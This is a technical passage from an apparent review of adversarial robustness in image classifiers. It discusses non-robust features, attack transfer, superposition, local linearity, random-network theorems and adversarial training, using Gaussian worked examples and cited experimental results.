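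Their first theorem replaces the fixed budget with a penalty of strength C on the size of the perturbation. In a direction with noise variance s, the attack raises the learner's loss, up to a constant factor, by

(Cs/(Cs − 1))² − 1.

This grows without limit as s falls towards 1/C. For a fixed total variance, the sum over all directions is smallest when every direction has the same variance, in which case the two measures of distance agree.

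At C = 8 in the running example, the increase is 3 for the strong feature and 0.31 for each weak one. The strong feature is more vulnerable here because it has less noise and the formula ignores the class means. A feature that is robust to an L-infinity attack can therefore be the more vulnerable one under this Euclidean measure.

Adversarial training in their model leaves the estimated means unchanged and inflates the estimated variances:

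Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² ),

where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the budget grows. With a Euclidean budget of about 1.1 in the running example, the strong feature's estimated variance rises from 0.25 to 0.47 and each weak feature's from 1 to 1.24. The weak share rises from 0.88 to 0.92, whereas adversarial training against an L-infinity attack of 0.6 would reduce it to zero. The Gaussian analysis and the image experiments of Ilyas and colleagues thus support the general idea that robustness depends on the attacker's measure of distance. They don't test the particular condition that a feature is non-robust when ε exceeds its class mean.

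Non-robust features don't always create a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and robust, but ordinary training finds a different one that is accurate but not robust.

### Why attacks transfer between models

An attack computed on one network often fools another. The Gaussian model predicts this, because the worst perturbation for each class depends only on the signs of the weights, and ordinary training with enough data gives each useful feature's weight the same sign as that feature's class mean. Tsipras and colleagues point out that attacks should therefore transfer between classifiers trained on independent samples.

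How well attacks transfer depends on the amount of training data. Suppose two learners in the running example each use ordinary training on 100 separate inputs. Nearly all their signs agree, and an attack with ε = 0.6 computed on one classifier makes the other wrong more than 97% of the time. With only ten inputs each, a learner gets about 17% of the weak features' signs wrong. The transferred attack then makes the second classifier wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 99% for an attack designed for that classifier.

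Ilyas and colleagues tested the link between transfer and shared features on five network architectures. They trained each one on the next-class images made with a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that reached the highest accuracy. Five architectures are a small sample, but we would expect this result if those architectures and the ResNet-50 were using the same non-robust features.

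### Attacks that contain no useful feature

The Gaussian model with plenty of data overstates how often attacks transfer, predicting that almost all of them do. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs attacks on real networks that don't transfer. The attacker pushes one network towards the target class while keeping a group of identically trained networks on the original class. If a useful feature for the target class were present, the other networks should respond to it too.

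New networks learn almost nothing from images made with Nakkiran's method. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment with both kinds of attack in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Networks trained on images from ordinary attacks reached test accuracies of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with next-class targets. Those trained on images from Nakkiran's method reached 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would achieve.

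Attacks like these also exist in the Gaussian model when data are scarce. Suppose we add a hundred features of pure noise to the running example and train on ten inputs. By chance, each noise feature gets a small positive or negative weight. An attack with ε = 0.6 that changes only the noise features raises the error from about 1% to 64%. The same attack leaves the error of a classifier trained on ten other inputs below 2%, because that classifier's accidental weights have different signs.

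Ilyas and colleagues accept that some attacks don't exploit useful features. They reply that useful non-robust features are enough to keep a network vulnerable unless training discourages it from using them. This defends their main claim but leaves open how many attacks exploit such features.

### Features that share too few dimensions

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) propose that the way a network represents features can make it vulnerable to attack. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't at right angles, which is called superposition. The features then interfere with each other, so a change in one also changes the network's measurements of others.

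Suppose a network stores the evidence for four classes in two dimensions, with A opposite C and B opposite D. Its score for A is the evidence for A minus the evidence for C, and its score for B is the evidence for B minus the evidence for D. An input has evidence of 0.90 for A, 0.65 for B, 0 for C and 0.10 for D, so A wins by 0.90 to 0.55. An attacker who can change each of the four evidence values by 0.1 lowers A and D and raises B and C. A's score falls to 0.70 and B's rises to 0.75, so the network answers B. But A still has the most evidence, 0.80 against 0.75 for B, so a network with four separate dimensions would answer A.

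Stevinson and colleagues trained small linear networks on a task of this kind. Each class has its own inputs, and the true label is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. They could therefore recompute the true label after every attack and count only attacks that left it unchanged. The best Euclidean attack can be calculated from the network's weights, and projected gradient descent found attacks close to it. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded at any budget tested.

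How often attacks transferred between networks depended on correlations in the data. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starting points arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When certain pairs of inputs tended to be active together, 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. Transfer can come from networks compressing the data in the same way, so it doesn't prove that an attack uses a non-robust feature of the kind Ilyas and colleagues describe.

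To test the idea on images, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer. They used the output weights to predict how an attack from one class to another would change the scores of all the other classes, then compared the predictions with real attacks. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.89 with a layer of 2 dimensions, 0.59 with 5 and 0.16 with 10, one for each class. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

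Part of the high correlation follows from the design. If two numbers determine all ten scores, an attack can hardly raise one score without moving the others predictably. The narrowest network also had a clean accuracy of only 59%, compared with 89% for the widest. A test without a narrow layer is more relevant to ordinary networks. Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, until 6 dimensions instead of 29 captured 95% of the variation in the network's representation. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

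These correlations describe the form of the attacks, not how often they succeed. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. Their image tests cover interference between classes at the output, but features in earlier layers may also interfere.

### Measuring which attacks use features

Crawford and colleagues classify attacks one at a time. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and average their outputs. They measure how far the perturbation changes this average and divide that change by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the copies classify the attacked image as a different class. A score near 0 means the attack works only on the original network, and they call such an attack an adversarial bug.

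The table gives their results for L-infinity attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The last column counts only successful attacks.

| Training | Budget ε | Accuracy under attack | Attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
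| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Most successful attacks at the smallest budget are bugs, and almost none are at 8/255. A network trained to recognise house numbers showed a similar change. Bugs still work at larger budgets, because an attack that works at 3/255 is also allowed at 8/255. But the algorithm keeps increasing the target class's score and, with a larger budget, finds the features that the copies share.

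Bugs are also more fragile than ordinary attacks. Crawford and colleagues altered attacked images with the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary attacks at 16/255 still produced the target class 95% of the time, but bugs made with Nakkiran's method did so only 4% of the time. The network returned to the original class for 86% of these bugs.

The score measures agreement between networks, so it can misclassify attacks. A useful feature would look like a bug if only one copy had learned it, and a weakness with no predictive value would look like a feature if all the copies shared it. The second error matters because Stevinson and colleagues found that networks trained from different starting points develop similar patterns of interference. Crawford and colleagues regard bugs and feature-based attacks as the ends of a continuous range.

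### Non-robust features in "robust" data

Crawford and colleagues also rebuilt the robust training set. The network trained on it was 42.2% accurate at ε = 3/255, compared with 3.7% for ordinary training on the original images. At ε = 8/255, the network trained on the robust set was only 2.0% accurate, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

Most of the successful attacks on this network at 8/255 apparently used features rather than bugs, since only 9.6% of them scored below 0.1. This is evidence against the idea that robust features leave a network exposed to bugs. Crawford and colleagues then used the network's features to build another "robust" training set. Its images looked more like the control images made from an ordinary network than like those in the first robust set.

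They conclude that the robust images still contained non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that this happens because the small patterns that non-robust features respond to are typically entangled with the larger patterns that people recognise. An image that reproduces the large pattern then tends to reproduce the small one too, and ordinary training can use either. In the running example, the strong and weak features are separate coordinates, so we can remove one kind without changing the other, but real images don't seem to allow this.

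### How much the feature account explains

If a score of at least 0.1 means that an attack uses non-robust features, about 36% of successful attacks on the ordinary network use them at a perturbation size of 1/255, 60% at 3/255 and nearly all at 8/255. For the adversarially trained network, the share is about 63% at 8/255.

It would be more useful to know how often attacks would succeed without the bugs. Crawford and colleagues come close to testing this with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It lowered the share of attacks scoring below 0.1 from 64% to 28% at 1/255, and from 40% to 16% at 3/255. Accuracy under attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1% at 1/255, but only from 3.7% to 7.5% at 3/255. The average L-infinity change needed to alter features that the copies share stayed at 0.013, or about 3/255, whereas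 adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

On this evidence, shared features are enough to make an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fail on almost every image at budgets of 3/255 and above, while bugs contribute substantially at smaller budgets. This supports the central mechanism of the Gaussian model at the budgets researchers usually test, if the shared features are predictive patterns in the data and not shared interference. The relabelling experiment supports that condition, because a new network learned from perturbations alone to classify 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly.

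## Do deep networks and real data meet the model's assumptions?

The formula for the robust error needs a linear score and a normally distributed margin. The results about the best possible classifier also need two Gaussian classes that share a covariance matrix. A deep network trained on photographs meets none of these conditions exactly, but some of them hold approximately when the perturbation is small.

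### A local version of the formula

Let m(x) be a network's margin on an input x, meaning its score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. The gradient ∇m(x) lists the slope of the margin in each coordinate. A small perturbation δ changes the margin by about ∇m(x)·δ, which is a weighted sum like the score of a linear classifier. The worst perturbation therefore lowers the margin by about ε‖∇m(x)‖₁, and

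robust error ≈ P[ m(x) < ε‖∇m(x)‖₁ ].

For a linear classifier, the gradient is y·w everywhere, so this becomes the earlier formula. In a deep network, the gradient varies from input to input, so no single L1 norm describes the whole network. Each input has its own approximate breaking point, m(x)/‖∇m(x)‖₁, and the robust error is the share of inputs whose breaking point is below ε.

The approximation fails if the gradient changes much within the allowed region. Let G be the largest L1 norm of the gradient anywhere in the cube of allowed inputs around x. The margin can't fall by more than εG, so no attack succeeds if m(x) exceeds εG. When G is close to ‖∇m(x)‖₁, the local formula is nearly exact, but G is hard to compute for a deep network.

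In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues tested the approximation on the loss instead of the margin. To first order, an L-infinity attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the L1 norm of the loss's gradient. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and attacked them with perturbations of up to 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255. The average gradient norm predicted almost exactly how often the attacks changed a network's answer, whichever training method was used.

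Two ways of making the networks more robust gave nearly the same results in the experiments. One trains on a mixture of clean and attacked images, and the other adds a penalty of ε/2 times the gradient norm to the loss. The two are equivalent if the loss is linear over the distance an attack moves an image. Training on multi-step attacks, which can follow a curved loss, gave much the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability.

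This is good evidence for local linearity at 1.3/255, but the usual budget of 8/255 is about six times as large.

The loss is also a less reliable guide than the margin, because it curves even when the score is linear. Take a logistic classifier with a margin of 4 and an attack that lowers it by 5. The loss rises from 0.02 to 1.31, but extrapolating from its slope at the original input gives only 0.11. The margin falls to −1, which correctly predicts an error.

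### Where one gradient step fails

A small example shows how curvature can mislead an attacker. Suppose a network's margin depends on the change t in one coordinate as

m = 0.3 + 0.5t − 2·max(0, t − 0.1).

At t = 0 the slope is 0.5, so a one-step attack lowers the coordinate. With a budget of 0.4, this reduces the margin to 0.1, and the input stays correctly classified. Raising the coordinate by 0.4 instead gives a margin of −0.1, so the input is misclassified. The local formula gives 0.6 as the smallest budget that causes an error, but the true value is 0.33.

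Taking more steps from the original input doesn't help here, because the slope keeps pointing the wrong way. A multi-step attack can succeed if it starts from a random point in the allowed region, since any start above 0.1 leads it to the error. Attackers therefore often combine many steps with random starts.

Adversarial training can produce networks that somewhat resist one-step attacks but fail under multi-step ones. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, recount that Goodfellow and colleagues made networks somewhat resistant to one-step attacks by training on them. In 2018, Madry and colleagues found that these networks still failed under multi-step attacks, and that training on multi-step attacks gave better robustness. A network trained against one-step attacks can lower its loss by making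 its gradient uninformative near the training inputs, which defeats the attack without moving the decision boundary farther away. Bubeck and colleagues say that explaining this theoretically is an open challenge.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, summarise the experimental evidence as suggesting that deep networks are locally linear but globally nonlinear. They attacked three models that describe pictures, using 1,000 gradient steps and L-infinity budgets between 0.002 and 0.005 (about 0.5/255 to 1.3/255). Attacks that disrupted the models' internal layers degraded the descriptions more than attacks that only raised the output loss. These models have no single margin to put into the formula, so the gradient of one output score can't fully describe their vulnerability, even at small budgets.

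### Gradients and image size

Goodfellow and colleagues expected the effect of an attack to grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct this to √d. Networks usually start training with random weights whose variance is proportional to 1/d, which keeps the scores about the same size for any number of inputs. A typical weight then has size about 1/√d, so the absolute values of d such weights add up to about √d.

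They prove that the same growth holds at the start of training for a wide class of networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The growth hardly depends on how the layers are arranged, although layers that average neighbouring values reduce the gradients. The proof doesn't cover residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged.

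To test whether training removes this dependence, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 images at each of four sizes, 32, 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side, enlarging the images by copying pixels. Across this range, d grows 64-fold and √d grows 8-fold. After ordinary training, the L1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d. Networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable, but their clean accuracy was the same.

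As in Shafahi and colleagues' experiment with enlarged digits, the extra vulnerability came from the networks, not the data. Adversarial training made vulnerability depend less on size, and its trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was about the same at every size. The attacks in this experiment were tiny, at 0.08% of the pixel range.

On photographs that were originally large, adversarially trained networks achieved a better trade-off at full resolution than on shrunken copies. The extra pixels in these photographs contained new information that adversarial training could use.

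Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that gradient norms fell on the training images during training but rose on the test images. Evaluating the local formula on training images will therefore underestimate the robust error. The last small gains in test accuracy came with a large increase in gradient norms, so stopping training earlier made the networks more robust.

### Objections to the linear explanation

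In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue that linearity and high dimension don't explain adversarial examples. Their first objection, discussed earlier, is that a linear score can grow with the number of inputs just as the attack's effect does.

To test this, they enlarged pictures of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both classifiers had a clean error of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the test images misclassified required a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

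The result agrees with the Gaussian formula, because interpolated pixels mostly repeat the old ones, and repeated features don't help an attacker if the classifier spreads its weight evenly over them. A support vector machine does this because it penalises the squared weights. The convolutional networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did become more vulnerable on copied pixels, so the linear model can underestimate the vulnerability of a network that fails to average the copies. When features instead share a fixed signal and have independent noise, the change an attack makes to the score does grow larger than the score itself.

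Tanay and Griffin also constructed a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples by their definition. The left half of each picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half. To change the predicted class, an attacker has to shift the right half past mid-grey, and a person would then also see the picture as closer to the other class.

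Measured from mid-grey, each pixel on the right has a class mean of 0.5 and no noise. The formula gives ε₅₀ = 0.5, with no errors below that budget and only errors above it. A linear classifier is therefore fragile only if it puts enough weight on features with small class means or no signal.

Their third objection is that the linear classifier's perturbation looks different from the deep network's. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that people would not connect the linear classifier's perturbation with 3s and 7s, but Tanay and Griffin find that it resembles the average 3 minus the average 7. The deep network's perturbation of the panda picture looks like noise. The attack on the linear classifier also used ε = 0.25, about 36 times the budget for the panda. The digit experiment is therefore weak evidence about why deep networks fail at budgets too small for people to notice.

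### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that a boundary can separate the classes well and still lie close to the data. If the inputs barely vary in some direction, tilting the boundary along that direction changes few of the classifier's answers but brings the boundary much closer to every input. In one of their examples, the variance is a million times smaller in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° along the low-variance direction changes 0.2% of the answers.

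We can reproduce this in the running example by adding a feature with a mean of 0 and noise of 0.001. Giving this feature the same weight as the strong one leaves the clean error at 2.3%, because the feature barely varies. But it doubles the L1 norm of the weights, which raises the robust error at ε = 0.6 from 21.2% to 65.5%. Doubling the new feature's weight raises the robust error to 94.5%. Unlike relying on the weak features, relying on this one increases the robust error without improving clean accuracy.

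Soft thresholding gives such a feature no weight, so adversarial training should remove the tilt. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training does the same in deep networks.

Tanay and Griffin measure vulnerability by the angle between a classifier's weights and the line through the two class means, which makes weights proportional to the class means the most robust. In the running example, the angle is 0° for those weights, 35° for the most accurate classifier and 72° for the strong-feature classifier. Under an L-infinity attack with ε = 0.6, the ranking reverses, with robust errors of 99.8%, 98.0% and 21.2%, respectively. The angle is suited to attacks with a Euclidean budget, so it can't replace the L1 norm here.

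### Networks with random weights

Theorists have proved that small perturbations can change the classifications of some nonlinear networks. Most of these results concern networks with random weights and attacks with bounded Euclidean norm.

The argument starts from a random linear classifier. In d dimensions, a random weight vector w is almost perpendicular to any fixed input x, so the score typically has magnitude about ‖w‖₂‖x‖₂/√d. The input is therefore about ‖x‖₂/√d from the boundary. For example, an input of length 100 with 10,000 coordinates is typically about 1 from the boundary.

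*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that the same distance, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to fool random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Gradient descent with very small steps finds the perturbation. The result holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which a robust classifier exists.

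Bubeck and colleagues prove that a single gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example for random two-layer networks. Their result covers smooth units and, if the hidden layer is somewhat wider than the input, ReLU units. It doesn't cover widths that grow exponentially with the input dimension d.

In the proof by Bubeck and colleagues, if the input has length √d, the score and the length of its gradient both stay near constant size as d grows. For smooth units, moving a distance r changes the gradient by at most about r/√d, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The network is therefore almost linear over any distance much smaller than √d, and a step of constant length is enough to reverse the score's sign. For ReLU networks, they note that the same attack direction works for every input, as it does for a linear classifier.

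*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that the relative size of the perturbation also goes to zero for other activation functions. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extend the result to any fixed number of layers, if the narrowest layer isn't too narrow compared with the widest. They also show that if the number of layers grows fast enough with d, a random network computes almost the same score for every input, and small perturbations no longer change the score's sign.

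These theorems concern Euclidean attacks, but the local formula gives a rough L-infinity equivalent. When the gradient's coordinates look like normal random numbers, its L1 norm is about 0.8√d times its Euclidean length. If a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values scaled to a typical size of 1, is a Euclidean distance of 1 from the boundary, an L-infinity budget of about 0.023 is enough to reach it.

A random network hasn't been trained on the labels, so its vulnerability doesn't show that trained networks are vulnerable for the same reason. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linear behaviour. Daniely and Schacham provide some evidence from networks with two to eight layers trained to tell even digits from odd ones. They scaled the images to length 28, so the distance to an adversarial example would be about 1 for a random network. For most of 1,000 test images,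 gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units.

### What training leaves in a nonlinear network

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, 2023) studies trained networks whose inputs lie in a lower-dimensional linear subspace of the input space. After standard gradient training, these networks have large gradients perpendicular to the subspace, so small Euclidean perturbations in those directions can change their predictions.

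Each gradient update adds a combination of training inputs to the weights of a first-layer unit. These inputs have no component perpendicular to the data, so the part of the weights in those perpendicular directions keeps its random starting value. These leftover weights don't affect the output on clean inputs, but an attacker can exploit them. Melamed shows that smaller starting weights or a penalty on squared weights can make the network more robust in these directions.

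A linear classifier has the same problem with features that are always zero in training. It doesn't arise in the running example because every feature varies, but natural images vary very little in many directions. Leftover weights can give a network the kind of tilted boundary that Tanay and Griffin describe.

Another problem appears when a class contains several distinct groups. Suppose each of the two classes has five groups, and the ten group centres are perpendicular to one another and each 10 units from the origin. One classifier's weights are the sum of the +1 class's centres minus the sum of the −1 class's centres. It classifies every centre correctly, but each is only 3.2 units from the boundary, because an attacker can also change the classifier's score by moving the input along the directions of the other nine centres.

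A ReLU network can do better with one hidden unit for each group. Each unit is active only when the input extends more than 5 units towards its group's centre, so the units for the other groups output zero. The boundary is then 7.1 units from each centre, half the distance between two centres, and no classifier can achieve a larger distance for all ten groups. With a hundred groups, the summed classifier's distance falls to 1, while the ReLU network's stays at 7.1.

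*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) addresses a failure in which gradient training on clustered data produces a non-robust two-layer network even though a robust one exists. The two-class Gaussian model can't represent this failure because each class has only one centre and the best linear classifier is also the most robust classifier of any kind.

### Does the error follow an S-curve?

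A deep network's breaking points need not be normally distributed, even if its score is nearly linear around each input. Crawford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results allow a rough check. Their ordinary ResNet-50 had an error under attack of 33.5% at 1/255 and 96.3% at 3/255. An S-curve through those two points has an ε₅₀ of about 1.4/255 and a clean error of 6%, which is plausible for such a network.

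At 5/255, however, the same curve predicts that fewer than one image in 10,000 survives, but 0.7% did. The adversarially trained network deviates in the same way. Its results at 8/255 and 16/255 give an ε₅₀ of about 9.7/255 and predict almost no correct answers at 32/255, but the network still classified 1.4% of images correctly.

In both networks, more images withstand large budgets than a normal distribution predicts. The attack algorithm may have missed adversarial examples for some of these images, so the true curves could be closer to the formula. The S-curve describes the middle of the range reasonably well, including the sevenfold increase in ε₅₀ from adversarial training, but it describes the last few percent of images poorly.

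### Overlapping classes

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the two classes in the model always overlap and every classifier makes some errors on clean data. In the running example, raising clean accuracy lowers robustness at ε = 0.6.

Real classes may not overlap in this way. If every input from one class differs from every input from the other by more than 2ε in at least one coordinate, some classifier makes no clean or robust errors. It labels each point with the class that has an input within ε of it, which is unambiguous because no point can be that close to both classes.

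If the strong feature's noise in the running example were instead spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3, the feature would always lie at least 0.7 on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses only this feature would then make no errors at ε = 0.6, with or without an attack, so the trade-off would disappear.

If we divide each class mean by its variance, as before, the strong feature gets a weight of 33 and the weak features together get 30. This classifier makes almost no errors on clean data, but it is still vulnerable, with a robust error of 28.5%. Training on clean data therefore doesn't necessarily find the robust classifier.

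Robust classifiers can also be hard to learn when they exist. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, learning one requires more data than standard learning does, and Daniely and Schacham cite a 2018 result by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn that robust training can be computationally harder than standard training. The smallest distance between sampled images from different classes can shrink but not increase as more images are added, so measuring it in a data set can't establish whether the classes overlap.

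Results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 at least limit how much of the error the data could make unavoidable. Crawford and colleagues' ordinary network correctly classified 0.7% of attacked images. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% with adversarial training on a much larger scale. Both networks were tested on the same classes with the same attack budget, so overlap between the classes can't explain most of the ordinary network's errors.

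The errors that remained in 2024 don't measure the overlap either, because they also reflect the limits of the network and its training, and because some of the attacked images no longer showed their original class to people. The 73.71% figure is an upper bound on that network's true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might have fooled it more often.

The model also assumes that both classes have the same covariance matrix, but Dobriban and colleagues describe earlier work on Gaussian classes with very different covariances. When one class barely varies in some direction, nearly all its inputs can lie close to the most accurate boundary.

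Suppose the data have a single feature and both classes have mean 0, but the noise has standard deviation 1 in one class and 0.001 in the other. The most accurate classifier assigns inputs within about 0.0037 of zero to the narrow class and has a clean error of 0.16%. A perturbation of 0.004 can push every input from the narrow class out of this range, so that the classifier gets it wrong. A linear classifier has only one threshold here, and even the best one misclassifies about a quarter of clean inputs, so the formula for linear classifiers can't describe the accurate classifier or its vulnerability to small perturbations.

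### Training at very large budgets

In *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, Hayes (2020) warns against drawing conclusions about deep networks from this model. A linear classifier can reach high clean accuracy on Gaussian data even when adversarial training uses a budget many times larger than the class means. But a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 127/255 and 255/255 never exceeded 10% accuracy, the rate for guessing.

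The linear classifier's success comes from the way its weights move during training. With the loss −m, each step of gradient descent changes a weight on average by

(learning rate) × (class mean − ε) if the weight is positive,

(learning rate) × (class mean + ε) if it is negative.

When ε exceeds the class mean, the weight falls while it is positive and rises while it is negative, so it hovers around zero. But it rises in larger steps than it falls, so it spends more of its time above zero. For the average change to be zero, the share of steps on which it is positive must be

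½(1 + class mean/ε).

At ε = 1.5 times the class mean, this is five sixths, which matches a worked example in Hayes. At 20 times the class mean, it is 52.5%.

When there are many features, weights that only slightly favor the right sign are enough for high accuracy. Hayes trained classifiers on 100 features with mean 1 and unit noise. At budgets of 1.5, 2 and 4, they reached perfect test accuracy. At a budget of 10, accuracy averaged 80–90% with the linear and cross-entropy losses, and swung between 0% and 100% with the hinge loss. If the weights are independent and spread evenly over the range in which they move, the calculated accuracy for the linear loss is about 89%.

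Such a classifier does not minimize the expected loss in adversarial training, which is lowest with all weights at zero when ε exceeds every class mean. The small weights that remain are a by-product of the step size, and they affect the predictions only because a linear classifier's predictions don't depend on the overall scale of its weights. Hayes does not claim that the resulting classifier is robust, and at these budgets no linear classifier with its boundary through the origin has a robust error below one half.

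One of Hayes's propositions is also too strong. Hayes states that any positive weights give the lowest possible clean error, but this is true only for a single feature. With two features of mean 1 and unit noise, equal weights give an error of 7.9%, while weights of 10 and 1 give 13.7%.

The comparison with CIFAR-10 is less surprising than it looks, because a budget of 127/255 lets the attacker turn every picture almost uniformly grey, which leaves the network nothing to learn from the attacked images. The network has no equivalent of the linear classifier's leftover signs.

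The difference matters little at the budgets in the running example. At ε = 0.6, the strong feature's mean still exceeds the budget, so its weight grows by 0.4 times the learning rate at every step, while the weak weights stay near zero. If all the weights start at zero and follow the average updates, the hundred weak features have at most about 2% of the total weight after 10,000 steps. Hayes's warning applies to clean accuracy when the training budget exceeds every class mean, and most results about robust error concern smaller budgets.
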